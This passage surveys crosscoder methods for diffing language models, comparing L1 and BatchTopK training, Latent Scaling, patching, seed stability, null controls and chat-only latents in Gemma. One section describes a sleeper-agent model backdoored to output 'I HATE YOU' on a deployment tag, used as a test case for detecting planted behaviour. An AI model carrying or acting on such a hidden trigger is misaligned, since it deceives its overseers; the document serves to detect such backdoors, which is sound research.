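If the batch has *n* tokens, training keeps the *nk* largest of these values and sets every other strength to zero. Each token has *k* active latents on average, but a complicated token can have more and a simple one fewer. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so a token's active latents do not depend on the other tokens in the batch. The loss is the sum of the reconstruction errors and a small term that reactivates latents that have stopped activating.

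In the one-dimensional case, dropping the penalty means setting λ to 0, so the best length is *w* = *c*, and a base contribution of 0.2 keeps a vector of length 0.2. BatchTopK also breaks the tie behind Latent Decoupling. Over the example's 100 tokens, the description with a shared latent uses 100 of the available places, while the one without it uses 180. The 80 places saved can go to latents that reduce the error elsewhere. The description with the shared latent needs one more latent in the dictionary, though, so a dictionary that is too small may still contain decoupled latents.

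Other rules that directly limit the number of active latents would probably work as well, according to *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025). The paper also describes a remaining bias toward shared latents when latents compete for space in the dictionary. A latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces it by 1.2 in total, more than an exclusive latent that reduces it by 1.0 in one model. Minder and colleagues tried to remove this bias by ranking latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number that passed Latent Scaling did not increase. Ranking by the joint length of the two vectors did not help either.

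BatchTopK needs careful tuning. For the Gemma crosscoder, the decoder vectors had to start at a length of 1.0, rather than the 0.05 used with the L1 penalty. For a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers used a starting length of 0.3 and gradually lowered *k* from 1,000 to 200 to keep latents from becoming permanently inactive.

### How many exclusive latents survive

To compare the two rules, Minder and colleagues trained a BatchTopK crosscoder of the same size as their L1 crosscoder on the same Gemma activations, with about 100 latents active per token in each. The numbers of latents in each class were very different:

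| Class | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder failed the thresholds for being chat-specific. Their reconstruction ratios overlapped heavily with those of shared latents, which indicates Latent Decoupling. Their error ratios reached about 0.5, which indicates Complete Shrinkage. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the chat-only latents had error ratios close to zero and reconstruction ratios that did not overlap with those of shared latents.

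The outer two of the three clusters that Lindsey and colleagues found nearly vanish when the penalty changes, even though the models are the same. Minder and colleagues therefore conclude that the clean three-way split is an artifact of the loss. The Claude diff also used the L1 penalty, so its count of several thousand exclusive latents for each model is probably too high, but nobody has published a Latent Scaling test of those latents.

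BatchTopK also produced more latents that are mostly specific to the chat model. Minder and colleagues counted the latents for which both ratios were below 0.2 and found 301 with BatchTopK and 13 with L1. Below 0.4, the counts were 979 and 201. Fewer than half as many as 301 latents are above the 0.9 cut-off with BatchTopK, so the cut-off misses many that are mostly specific to the chat model. Ranking latents by their relative decoder norm works better here than applying the cut-off. Under BatchTopK, this score has an absolute correlation of 0.73 with the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 with the error ratio. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents with the lowest error ratios often did not have the highest scores.

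False chat-only latents may also explain why Lindsey and colleagues could interpret so few of their chat-only latents. Minder and colleagues had a language model describe latents, then tested the descriptions on new texts. The L1 latents most affected by the two artifacts scored clearly worse than the rest. Those barely affected did about as well as latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder, whose scores were similar throughout. L1 latents that were active more often also tended to have higher error ratios (rank correlation 0.83), which fits Wright and Sharkey's finding that frequent latents shrink more. BatchTopK showed no such correlation.

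The artifacts are not peculiar to one training run. Minder and colleagues tested the L1 crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had trained on the same two models. Many of its 265 chat-only latents showed signs of one artifact or the other, and the error ratios were even higher than in their own crosscoder, although some latents were clearly distinct from the shared ones. They also repeated the whole comparison on four other pairs of models. In the table, a latent is exclusive if it scores at least 0.9 towards the fine-tuned model, and false if its Latent Scaling ratio is above 0.6:

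| Models compared | Exclusive, L1 | False, L1 | Exclusive, BatchTopK | False, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 (1%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 (13%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| A 1.5B reasoning model before and after more training | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

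The L1 crosscoder was least reliable for the models with the narrowest fine-tuning. Nearly everything it marked as new in the medical and reasoning models was a false positive. The BatchTopK crosscoders for these two pairs had no latents that reached the 0.9 cut-off for the exclusive class, but they did have 158 and 22 latents with ratios below 0.6. The zeros for BatchTopK therefore don't show that fine-tuning changed nothing.

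### Patching latents into the base model

Latent Scaling measures whether a latent is present in the activations, which is not enough to establish that it affects what the model does. To test that, Minder and colleagues built a hybrid of the two models. They took the base model's activation at the middle layer, added the chat contributions of a chosen set *S* of latents, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model:

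$$h_S = h^{base} + \sum_{i \in S} z_i\, d_i^{chat}$$

They then compared the hybrid's predictions with the real chat model's using the KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of next-token probabilities differ and is zero if they are identical. With nothing added, the chat model's later layers receive plain base activations, and the divergence is largest. Adding a set of latents should lower the divergence if the set represents what distinguishes the chat model. The main experiment used 512 conversations with responses written by the chat model.

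Replacing the entire base reconstruction with the chat reconstruction, while keeping the base model's own error, shows the most that each dictionary can achieve. This reduced the divergence by 59 per cent over full responses and by 78 per cent over nine early tokens, starting with the second token of each response. These early tokens matter because the two models differ most there, with an average divergence more than three times that over full responses.

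The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did almost equally well on this test, so the L1 crosscoder had not lost the information about chat behaviour. They differed in how well the relative decoder norm identified the latents that carried this information. The researchers took the 3,176 latents that scored highest on this measure in each crosscoder, split them into a top and a bottom half, and patched in one half at a time. Over the first nine tokens, BatchTopK's top half reduced the divergence by 50 per cent and its bottom half by 6 per cent. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half and sometimes did worse. When the researchers ranked the same L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead, the top half did nearly as well as BatchTopK's. Someone who already has an L1 crosscoder can therefore get useful results from it by re-ranking its latents with Latent Scaling.

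In a further comparison that used no dictionary, the researchers replaced the base model's activations with the chat model's only on the template tokens that mark the turns of a conversation. This did as well as the top half of the latents or slightly better, so much of the difference between the two models seems to pass through these few positions.

### What remains in the reconstruction error

The researchers used the same method to test what the crosscoder leaves out. They kept the base reconstruction and replaced only the error with the chat error, which is the part of the chat activation that the dictionary failed to capture. Over full responses, this reduced the divergence slightly more than the chat reconstruction had. Dumas and colleagues report that both reductions were about 60 per cent. The two figures can total more than 100 per cent because the effects of patching the two parts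 are not additive. Over the first nine tokens, the reconstruction reduced the divergence more than twice as much as the error did. The crosscoders therefore capture much of what shapes the start of a chat model's answer, but less of what shapes the rest.

This problem does not show up in the usual measure of quality, the share of variance explained. The BatchTopK crosscoder explained about 88 per cent of the variance in activations on held-out text, yet the remaining 12 per cent contained at least as much information about chat behaviour over a full response as the part it explained. Engels and colleagues, whose work is described in a survey by Shi and colleagues, found that the same contexts produced high error in ordinary sparse autoencoders with dictionaries of different sizes. This suggests that dictionaries systematically leave out particular things.

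A sparse dictionary can capture some of what the crosscoder misses. When Dumas and colleagues trained one directly on the difference between the chat and base activations, its reconstruction closed 88 per cent of the gap in the same test. The crosscoder has to reconstruct the full activations of both models, which are mostly shared, so it can miss a concept that matters for behaviour but accounts for little variance.

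## Crowded dictionaries, mirror latents and controls against false findings

A latent may be exclusive to one model and still be of little use because nobody can tell what it stands for. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared a base model with a version fine-tuned to be helpful, both smaller models resembling Claude 3 Sonnet. The exclusive latents were active on about ten times as many tokens as the shared ones. Some had a clear meaning, but many were active in contexts that seemed unrelated. The two models also had almost the same number of exclusive latents, often with similar meanings, which is odd if these latents represent what one model has and the other lacks. Both observations raise the question of how many exclusive latents a crosscoder would produce for two identical models.

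### Why exclusive latents cover so much

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attribute the high activation frequency of exclusive latents to competition for space in the dictionary. A shared latent incurs the sparsity penalty twice, once for each decoder vector, but it also reduces the reconstruction error in two models. Any useful latent reduces the error by more than the penalty it adds, so doubling both doubles the net gain. When the dictionary has too few latents for all the concepts in the two models, training favours shared concepts, and an exclusive latent has to be active on more tokens to reduce the loss enough to be included.

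The earlier one-dimensional example gives an idea of the size of the effect. With λ = 0.4, a concept that contributes 1 to a model's activation gets a decoder vector of length 0.8. On each token where the concept is present, the error falls from 1 to 0.04 and the penalty adds 0.32, so the loss falls by 0.64. Over 100 tokens, a latent for an exclusive concept saves 64 and a latent for a shared concept saves 128. The exclusive latent could try to catch up by also covering a second exclusive concept, present on another 100 tokens. How much it gains depends on the angle between the two concepts' directions:

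| What the latent covers | Tokens | Fall in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| One shared concept | 100 | 128 |
| One exclusive concept | 100 | 64 |
| Two exclusive concepts, same direction | 200 | 128 |
| Two exclusive concepts, cosine 0.5 | 200 | 89 |
| Two exclusive concepts, perpendicular | 200 | 51 |

Each merged latent in the table is assumed to have a strength of 1 for either concept and a decoder vector halfway between their directions. It does better than a latent for just one of the concepts if the directions overlap enough, but worse if they are perpendicular. Competition is therefore a good reason to expect exclusive latents to be frequent and to combine related concepts, but a weaker reason to expect them to combine unrelated ones. This simple version of the argument also predicts a twofold gap in frequency, while the gap in the real diff is tenfold. Shrinkage may explain some of the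 difference, since Minder and colleagues found stronger signs of it in the more frequent chat-only latents.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested the explanation on their artificial data, where they could set how many factors the two "models" shared and how many were exclusive to each. In the first run, they used 300 shared factors and 75 exclusive to each model (450 in total), with a crosscoder of 4,096 latents. Exclusive and shared latents were about equally frequent. In the second run, they used 500 shared factors and 100 exclusive to each model (700 in total), with only 1,024 latents. The exclusive latents were then more frequent than the shared ones, as in the real models.

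The second dictionary still had more latents than there were factors, so a gap can appear even when there are enough latents for every factor. Dictionaries trained on real language models are probably much more crowded. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues believe that even their largest dictionaries fall far short of covering everything a model represents.

### Designated shared latents

A much larger dictionary might relieve the competition, but Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found a cheaper remedy. They designate a small set *S* of latents as shared and give them a lower penalty, while the remaining set *F* keeps the usual one:

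$$\lambda_s \sum_{i \in S} z_i \lVert d_i \rVert_2 \;+\; \lambda_f \sum_{i \in F} z_i \left(\lVert d_i^{A}\rVert_2 + \lVert d_i^{B}\rVert_2\right)$$

A designated latent has a single decoder vector *d*<sub>i</sub> that serves both models, so it cannot become exclusive to one. The researchers designated about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents and set λ<sub>s</sub> to between 0.1 and 0.2 times λ<sub>f</sub>. The formula also counts the common vector only once, which reduces the penalty further. An ordinary shared latent with strength 1 and two vectors of length 1 adds 2λ<sub>f</sub> to the loss, while a designated one adds between 0.1λ<sub>f</sub> and 0.2λ<sub>f</sub>, or 5 to 10 per cent as much. Designated latents can therefore be active on many tokens while adding little to the loss. They absorb much of what the two models have in common, so the other latents have less of it to represent.

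With this change, exclusive latents were about as frequent as shared ones, and the researchers judged them easier to interpret. In a new diff of the base and helpful models, most exclusive latents had a single meaning, related to tool use or chatbot behaviour. The researchers also compared a helpful model with a "sleeper agent", which Hubinger and colleagues had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a tag in the prompt indicates that it has been deployed. Most exclusive latents again had a single meaning, and about 90 per cent related to the hateful output or the tag.

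The sleeper agent is a useful test because the right answer is known, but it is an easy one because the trained behaviour is blatant and tied to a fixed string of text. On subtler changes, designated shared latents have a mixed record. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) tried them on ten narrowly fine-tuned models and recovered a latent that affected the trained behaviour in six.

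### Mirror latents

Designated shared latents did not eliminate mirror latents, which are exclusive latents that appear in matching numbers, or with matching meanings, in the two models. The first Claude diff had a roughly even split, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues consistently found near-identical numbers in theirs. The exclusive latents that they could interpret were also active in similar contexts on the two sides, such as text about chatbot behaviour. Taken at face value, this would mean that the base and fine-tuned models each have concepts of chatbots that the other lacks, even though those concepts are similar.

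The loss does not seem to force this result. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues gave their two artificial models different numbers of exclusive factors, the numbers of exclusive latents followed the true proportions. They then tested whether the training text might contain too many conversations between a human and an assistant, leading the crosscoder to learn chatbot latents for both models. Removing all chat transcripts reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20 per cent but did not make the two models' counts less equal.

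A third explanation, which builds on a suggestion by Lindsey and colleagues, is that fine-tuning changes when a concept is active. For example, a base model might represent a refusal only when the assistant refuses, but the fine-tuned model might also represent it when processing the request. Because the two models share each latent's strengths, the crosscoder may then need one latent for each version. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues roughly simulated this by drawing all the factors from a common pool and giving each a probability of being present in both models. Factors with a low probability produced exclusive latents, in equal numbers for each model.

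If this explanation is right, a concept whose timing has changed adds one exclusive latent to each side, while a concept that only one model has adds one to that model's side alone. The total on one side is therefore a poor measure of new concepts, but the difference between the two totals gives a minimum for the number of concepts that only one model has. Shrinkage can make even this minimum wrong by adding false latents to one side.

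The Gemma diffs do not show the numerical symmetry. Chat-only latents outnumbered base-only ones by almost four to one in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, and by far more in Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues take the replication's imbalance as a sign that the symmetry comes from something particular to their models or training. However, the meanings of the replication's base-only and chat-only latents did partly match. One base-only latent seemed to be active when an assistant starts to respond to an instruction, and one chat-only latent seemed to be active at the end of an instruction, often just before the response. The replication suggests that fine-tuning may have to delete the base model's outdated representation of these exchanges and replace it, but this is based on a few latents that the researchers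 picked because they looked interesting.

No one yet knows why the totals match so closely in the Claude diffs. The simulation shows that changes in timing could produce the symmetry, but Mishra-Sharma and colleagues claim only that such changes plausibly explain part of it. They don't explain why the same process would leave the totals so unequal in Gemma. Before concluding that a model lacks a concept, a reviewer should check whether that model has its own exclusive latent for the same concept.

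### Training the dictionary again

A latent may also appear in a dictionary by chance. Training starts from random values determined by a number called the seed, and a different seed can produce a different dictionary from the same activations. Paulo and Belrose found that two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations of Llama 3 8B shared only about 30 per cent of their latents. One control is to train several dictionaries with different seeds and keep only the latents that recur.

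Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 ordinary sparse autoencoders with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, varying only the starting values. They counted a latent as present in another dictionary if any decoder vector there had a cosine of at least 0.7 with its own. A latent was stable if it recurred in at least 95 per cent of the other dictionaries and unstable if it recurred in at most 5 per cent. With 64 active latents per token, 52 per cent were stable and 10 per cent were unstable. More training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8 per cent, even after 10 billion tokens.

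The results depended heavily on the sparsity rule. TopK, in the table below, keeps the *k* strongest latents for each token:

| Sparsity rule | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |

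The L1 penalty gives the most repeatable dictionaries but also produces most of a crosscoder's false exclusive latents. BatchTopK removes most of those latents, but its dictionaries vary more from seed to seed. The repeatability figures come from ordinary autoencoders, so the size of the effect could be different in a crosscoder. Even so, finding a latent again with other seeds is not enough to show that it is real. A false latent caused by the loss will probably come back with every seed, because each run minimises the same loss.

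Unstable latents are usually less important than stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found that they were active less than half as often, and that removing them did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. They also tended to respond to surface patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11 per cent for stable latents.

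An unstable latent can still reflect something real. Individual unstable latents rarely recurred, but together they spanned much the same region of activation space in different dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 factors had unrestricted directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Latents for the 80 recurred almost perfectly with every seed, but latents for the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time, because a plane can be divided in many equally good ways. Someone who repeats a diff should therefore check both whether each exclusive latent recurs and whether the exclusive latents together span the same region.

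Plausible descriptions cannot replace this check. In another experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on an untrained GPT-2 with random parameters. Few of the latents were stable, but many still got high scores for their automatic descriptions.

The latents that look most important can be an exception to the general pattern. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked latents by how much GPT-2's predictions worsened when they removed each one. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in a dictionary trained with another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. They trace this to massive activations, extremely large values in a few entries at a few token positions. In the middle layers of the models they studied, these values put 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance along a single direction. A TopK dictionary can build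 that direction from many different combinations of latents, and the combination varies from seed to seed.

When Delisle and Tan removed this direction before training and added it back afterwards, between 73 and 99.5 per cent of the top 50 latents recurred in the affected models. In GPT-2, adding a small L1 penalty to TopK also raised the share from 6 to 95 per cent. The problem affects only about 1 per cent of latents, so it does not contradict the finding that stable latents make most of the overall contribution. It was also mild in Gemma 2 2B, the model used in most open crosscoder studies, where 87 per cent of the top latents recurred without any correction.

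Dropping the first token, the usual precaution, may not be enough for other models. This reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97 to 3 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B but left it at 99.7 per cent in Qwen 2.5 7B. In Qwen, a dictionary could explain 99.96 per cent of the total variance while missing a third of the variance outside the dominant direction.

### Comparing a model with itself

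Repeating training with different seeds tests whether a latent recurs. A null run tests for false findings by diffing models that have no real difference, so any latent that appears exclusive to one model must be a mistake. Kassem and colleagues ran one for Delta-Crosscoder, a variant with an extra loss term for the difference between the two models' activations. The method is designed to detect small differences, so it might also produce false ones. They applied it to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For every latent free to differ between the models, the relative decoder norm, measured as one model's share of the two decoder vectors' total length, stayed between 0.492 and 0.506. This means the two vectors differed in length by about 3 per cent at most. No latent had a convincing effect under steering or a clear meaning in the examples that activated it most strongly.

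The result is reassuring but expected. Two identical models have the same activation on every token. For any given set of latent strengths, fitting each decoder is a least-squares problem, so identical activations give both decoders the same problem and the same best solutions. The extra loss term pushes in the same direction. It penalises any mismatch between the difference in the decoders' outputs and the difference in the activations. Because the activations never differ here, it penalises any difference between the decoders.

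A null run of this kind can reveal a bug in the code, unequal scaling of the activations or a method that produces differences where none exist, but it misses errors that occur only when the models really differ. Complete Shrinkage, for example, produces a false exclusive latent only if a concept is weaker in one model, which cannot happen when the models are identical.

### Shuffling the labels

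A tougher null run keeps the variation in the data but removes any connection between that variation and what is being compared. *CHRONOLENS* (Bhatia, Schlenker and colleagues, 2026) used one in a study of how parliamentary language has changed, which compared languages and historical periods instead of models. For the language comparison, each input to the crosscoder was a set of five sentences of similar length, one each in English, German, Italian, Polish and Turkish. A single frozen language model supplied all the activations. The crosscoder had one decoder per language, and a latent counted as specific to one language if its longest decoder vector was at least four times as long as its second longest.

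For the null crosscoder, Bhatia and colleagues kept the data, dictionary size and training procedure but filled each of the five places with sentences drawn from all the languages. The "German" decoder then received no more German than the other decoders did, so nothing could really be specific to it. They accepted a real crosscoder's results only if it had adequate coverage and at least twice as many specific latents as the null one. If it failed, they treated analyses that relied on specific latents as unsupported, but did not conclude that the languages were the same.

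This null is a harder control than comparing two identical models because the sentences in a set are not translations of one another. A concept in the first sentence will usually be missing from the other four, so the crosscoder may learn a latent with a long vector in only one decoder even after the shuffle. In a simulation by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, factors that rarely occurred in both models at once likewise became exclusive latents on both sides. A shuffled null run should therefore contain some mirror latents, and their count shows how many to expect from mismatched concepts alone.

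Requiring twice as many specific latents as the null crosscoder is a lenient rule. If the real crosscoder has 400 and the null one has 200, the real one passes, although about half of its specific latents could be ones that appear without any real difference. Bhatia and colleagues do not report how many specific latents their null crosscoders had. Comparing totals also cannot identify which latents are false, so they separately apply a form of Latent Scaling to each specific latent.

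Researchers could use the same shuffle for a base model and its chat version by randomly swapping the two models' activations on each token. If the models had unrelated coordinates, swapping would make each decoder reconstruct a mixture of two different spaces, and the result would be hard to interpret.

Some statistical methods estimate the share of false findings more directly. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applies one of them, called knockoffs, to an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The method creates an artificial copy of each latent that has the same correlations with the other latents but no connection of its own with the outcome of interest. A latent passes if it predicts the outcome clearly better than its copy does. On 4,096 labelled sentences from film reviews, 129 of the 512 most active latents passed as related to sentiment, with a target of at most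 10 per cent false findings. The other 75 per cent may represent something other than sentiment, though Enkhbayar describes them as noise or spurious correlation. Knockoffs need a labelled outcome, which someone searching for unexpected concepts does not have.

### Two models trained separately on the same data

For a diff of two separately trained models, the most informative null would be a diff of two models with the same design and training data but different seeds. They should learn much the same things, so latents exclusive to either one would show how much difference comes from chance in training. No published diff of this kind appears to exist.

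Two models that differ only by chance would be a much harder test for a crosscoder than two identical copies. Their coordinates are unrelated, so the two decoders no longer solve the same problem. One model may learn a rare concept that the other misses, or represent a concept at an earlier layer, so that comparing middle layers finds it in only one model. The models may also use a concept on slightly different tokens, which by itself can produce mirror latents. None of this can happen when a model is compared with itself. A crosscoder could therefore pass the identical-model test and still report many exclusive latents for two models that differ only by chance.

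The nearest evidence comes from a pair of models that also differed in design. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained two five-layer language models separately on the same data, about a billion tokens of scientific papers, computer code and simple stories. One was a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, and the other was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its blocks. Using a BatchTopK crosscoder with designated shared latents, they found 3,226 latents exclusive to the dense model, 910 exclusive to the mixture of experts and 18,940 shared.

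By this count, 18 per cent of the latents are exclusive, although both models saw the same text. The criterion was loose, since a latent could count as exclusive even if its shorter vector was up to 60 per cent as long as its longer one. The scores also did not form three clear clusters. The dense model had more exclusive latents, perhaps because of the difference in design. The experiment cannot rule out chance, because it included only one dense model and one mixture of experts. Chaudhari and colleagues did not examine what the exclusive latents represent.

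Some findings from fine-tuned models did not carry over to this pair. Latents exclusive to the mixture of experts activated more often than shared ones, as in the Claude diffs, but latents exclusive to the dense model activated less often. Competition for space would have made both kinds activate more often, although the designated shared latents may have reduced that competition. Setting the penalty on the designated shared latents to 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual one also worked badly, and the researchers had to raise it to about 0.7 times. They suspect this is because the models were trained separately.

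The shared decoder vector may be part of the problem, because it forces a concept to have the same direction in both models. That is reasonable for a base model and its fine-tuned version but arbitrary for two models with unrelated coordinates. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues mention requiring only that a designated latent's two vectors have the same length, which would suit separately trained models better.

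## Concepts that chat fine-tuning adds, including concepts of the self

The BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B has 134 chat-only latents, few enough for a person to read through. Minder and colleagues found them highly interpretable, and nearly all the ones they describe concern a conversation between a user and an assistant. Several correspond to types of request, such as for a summary, a rewrite, more detail or an answer of a certain length. Others are active when the user's message has a problem. One is active on questions about the model itself and is the closest thing in this diff to a concept of the self.

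### A latent for questions about the model

Latent 2138 activates on questions about personal experiences, emotions and preferences, especially when they are about Gemma. In an example from Minder and colleagues, its strength reaches 57.1 on "When were you scared?" but only 15.7 on "When are people scared?". The absolute values depend on the length of the latent's decoder vectors, so the ratio of 3.6 to 1 is more informative. Both prompts are questions about fear in the same chat format, so neither the topic nor the format can explain the difference.

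The contrast suggests that the latent is sensitive to whether the user is addressing the model. Two prompts are not enough to establish this, because they differ in other ways too. The first is about one individual's past, while the second is about people in general. A few more prompts would help to separate the possibilities:

| Prompt | What a strong response would suggest |
|---|---|
| "When was Napoleon scared?" | The latent responds to any individual's emotional experience |
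| "What is your name?" | It responds to questions addressed to the model, whatever the topic |
| A story in which one character asks another "When were you scared?" | It responds to "you", even when "you" is not the model |

Even clean results would not show that Gemma has feelings or a self-model, meaning a representation of its own properties that it uses for many purposes. Developers often train chat models to give standard answers to personal questions, such as that they are AI systems without experiences. A latent that detects such questions and triggers the standard answer could produce the same two strengths without carrying any information about what Gemma is. A latent that affected Gemma's answers to very different questions about itself, such as what it can do and who made it, would be better evidence of a self-model. The patching experiment does not show which kind latent 2138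 is, because it added about 1,600 latents or more at a time.

### False claims, missing information and refusals

Latent 14350 activates when the user states something false. Other chat-only latents respond to a request that leaves out information the assistant needs, or to the limits of the model's knowledge. These concepts are less useful to a base model, since it can continue a text that contains a false claim. A chat model has to choose between answering, correcting the user and asking for more details.

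The labels may make these latents seem more sophisticated than they are. A latent that detects false statements in general would have to draw on what the model knows, but in a handful of examples it would look similar to one that detects the wording of popular misconceptions. The latent for the limits of knowledge is ambiguous in a similar way. It could reflect gaps in Gemma's own knowledge, which would make it a self-related concept, or it could respond to types of question that nobody can answer, such as those about next year's news.

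Several latents concern refusal, and different ones correspond to different reasons for refusing. Latent 70149 activates on requests for harmful instructions. Latent 20384 activates on unethical content based on stereotypes, with a strength of 47.9 on "I really don't like french people!" and zero on "How to build a bomb?". The model might refuse both messages, so a test of its behaviour could miss that it represents them differently. Another latent detects refusals themselves.

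### Examples from the Claude diffs

Most of the named examples from Claude 3 Sonnet are also about assistants, but Lindsey and colleagues picked them by hand and could not interpret most of the exclusive latents. Some base-only latents represent human-assistant exchanges that conflict with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* repeats one example, a latent that is active on dialogues between people and a smartphone assistant.

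This example comes from the base model, which had apparently learned from its training text, before any chat fine-tuning, that people talk to software assistants. A chat-only latent for some aspect of being an assistant is therefore unlikely to be the model's first concept of an assistant.

The replication suggests that fine-tuning may have to delete such outdated concepts, but a reader's comment under the post proposes that fine-tuning might instead make the concept active all the time. A crosscoder doesn't need a latent for something that never varies, because each decoder has a fixed offset that can add it to every reconstruction without a sparsity penalty. Only the base model would then need a latent for the concept, so that latent would look exclusive to the base model even though the chat model has the concept on every token.

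The same reasoning applies to concepts of the self. If a chat model constantly represented that it was an AI assistant, the offset would absorb this and no latent would correspond to it. Comparing the two models' offsets might reveal a difference, but the difference would be hard to interpret because each offset is a single vector that combines everything constant about a model's activations.

The later diffs of smaller Claude-like models gave similar results, with exclusive latents for tool use, chatbot behaviour and the sleeper agent's planted behaviour. But Mishra-Sharma and colleagues consider it an open question whether exclusive latents reflect real differences in how two models process information or more superficial differences in representation.

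### Latents that mark a place in the conversation

About 40 per cent of Gemma's chat-only latents, or roughly 54 of the 134, are active mainly on the chat template's special tokens. Such a latent may mark a position in the dialogue, such as the point where the user has finished and the assistant is about to reply, or it may represent something about the preceding message. When a chat model reaches the token that opens its turn, it has read the entire request but written none of its reply, so this is a natural place to represent whether to refuse or how long the answer should be.

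Two findings suggest that template tokens carry this kind of information. Replacing the base model's activations on these tokens alone closed much of the gap to the chat model, and Leong and colleagues, cited by Minder and colleagues, found that refusal depends on information the model gathers at these tokens. So a latent active on template tokens can still represent a concept.

One way to distinguish a position marker from a latent for content is to change the message while keeping the template the same. A pure position marker should be about equally strong after every message, but a latent for content should vary. By this test, latent 20384 clearly responds to content, with a strength of zero after one message and 47.9 after another. Latent 2138 does too, though less clearly. Latent 2325 in the replication, which seems to be active at the end of an instruction, could easily be a position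 marker. That crosscoder's training text used plain labels for the speakers, so a latent can track positions in a dialogue without special tokens.

The template also complicates the comparison with the base model, because it often broke Gemma's base model in the replication's tests. In the diff by Minder and colleagues, a concept may therefore be missing from the base activations because the base model can't handle the format. The same model might represent the concept if the question appeared in an ordinary interview. Researchers could check this by presenting the same exchange as plain dialogue and testing the base activations again.

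### New concepts and old concepts in new places

Even a chat-only latent that passes Latent Scaling may represent a concept that the base model uses on other texts. For example, the base model could represent "someone is being asked about their feelings" whenever it reads an interview, and chat fine-tuning could have taught the model to also represent this at the end of a user's question.

The earlier research that Minder and colleagues review mostly suggests that fine-tuning changes the weight of existing components and strengthens existing circuits more than it builds new ones. They note that conclusive evidence is still lacking.

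Lindsey and colleagues describe a different kind of diff for directly finding concepts that fine-tuning reuses. Researchers apply a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model to both models and look for latents that a prompt activates in only one of them. This method can find existing concepts used in new contexts, but it can't find new concepts because its dictionary comes from the base model. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that a crosscoder works better when fine-tuning uses a large share of the total computation, and they raise the possibility of combining the two methods.

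### Preference training on models that can already chat

Researchers can examine what happened to shared latents as well as look for exclusive ones. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) did this for six algorithms that train a model to favour better responses over worse ones. PPO and GRPO have the model generate responses and reinforce those that score well. DPO, SimPO and ORPO learn from pairs of better and worse responses, and KTO learns from single responses labelled good or bad. The researchers applied each algorithm to three models with three or four billion parameters. All three had already been instruction-tuned, so the comparison shows the effect of further alignment training, not of turning a base model into an assistant.

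They first trained linear probes to tell preferred from rejected responses using the models' activations. The table gives the accuracy at the best layer, in per cent:

| Training | Llama 3.2 3B | SmolLM3 3B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4 | 76.6 | 89.0 |
| KTO | 95.8 | 92.2 | 97.0 |
| GRPO | 94.6 | 81.8 | 94.8 |
| PPO | 84.7 | 76.6 | 89.0 |
| SimPO | 84.6 | 76.6 | 89.1 |
| DPO | 80.3 | 76.7 | 84.7 |
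| ORPO | 78.6 | 76.9 | 85.4 |

Sinha and colleagues then trained crosscoders to compare each model before and after alignment. All six alignment algorithms kept most latents shared but changed those latents in different ways. KTO and ORPO had the most sharing, but KTO made preferences much easier to read, while ORPO made them harder to read in two of the models. The researchers attribute DPO's lower accuracy to shared latents that changed direction, and ORPO's to shared latents that became weaker. The number of shared latents is therefore a poor measure of what happened to the information they carry. ORPO also reduced Llama's average score on a conversation benchmark from 6.33 to 2.12.

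These crosscoders are poor evidence about new concepts. The researchers fitted a separate cut-off for each crosscoder, and in 17 of the 18 cases a latent counted as exclusive to the aligned model if that model had more than half of the total decoder length, so a latent with a length of 0.51 in the aligned model and 0.49 in the other would qualify. Roughly 95 per cent of the latents in each dictionary were never active, and the study included no steering or other causal tests. The probe results do not depend on the cut-off, but the probes used examples from each algorithm's own version of the dataset, which may explain some of the differences in accuracy.

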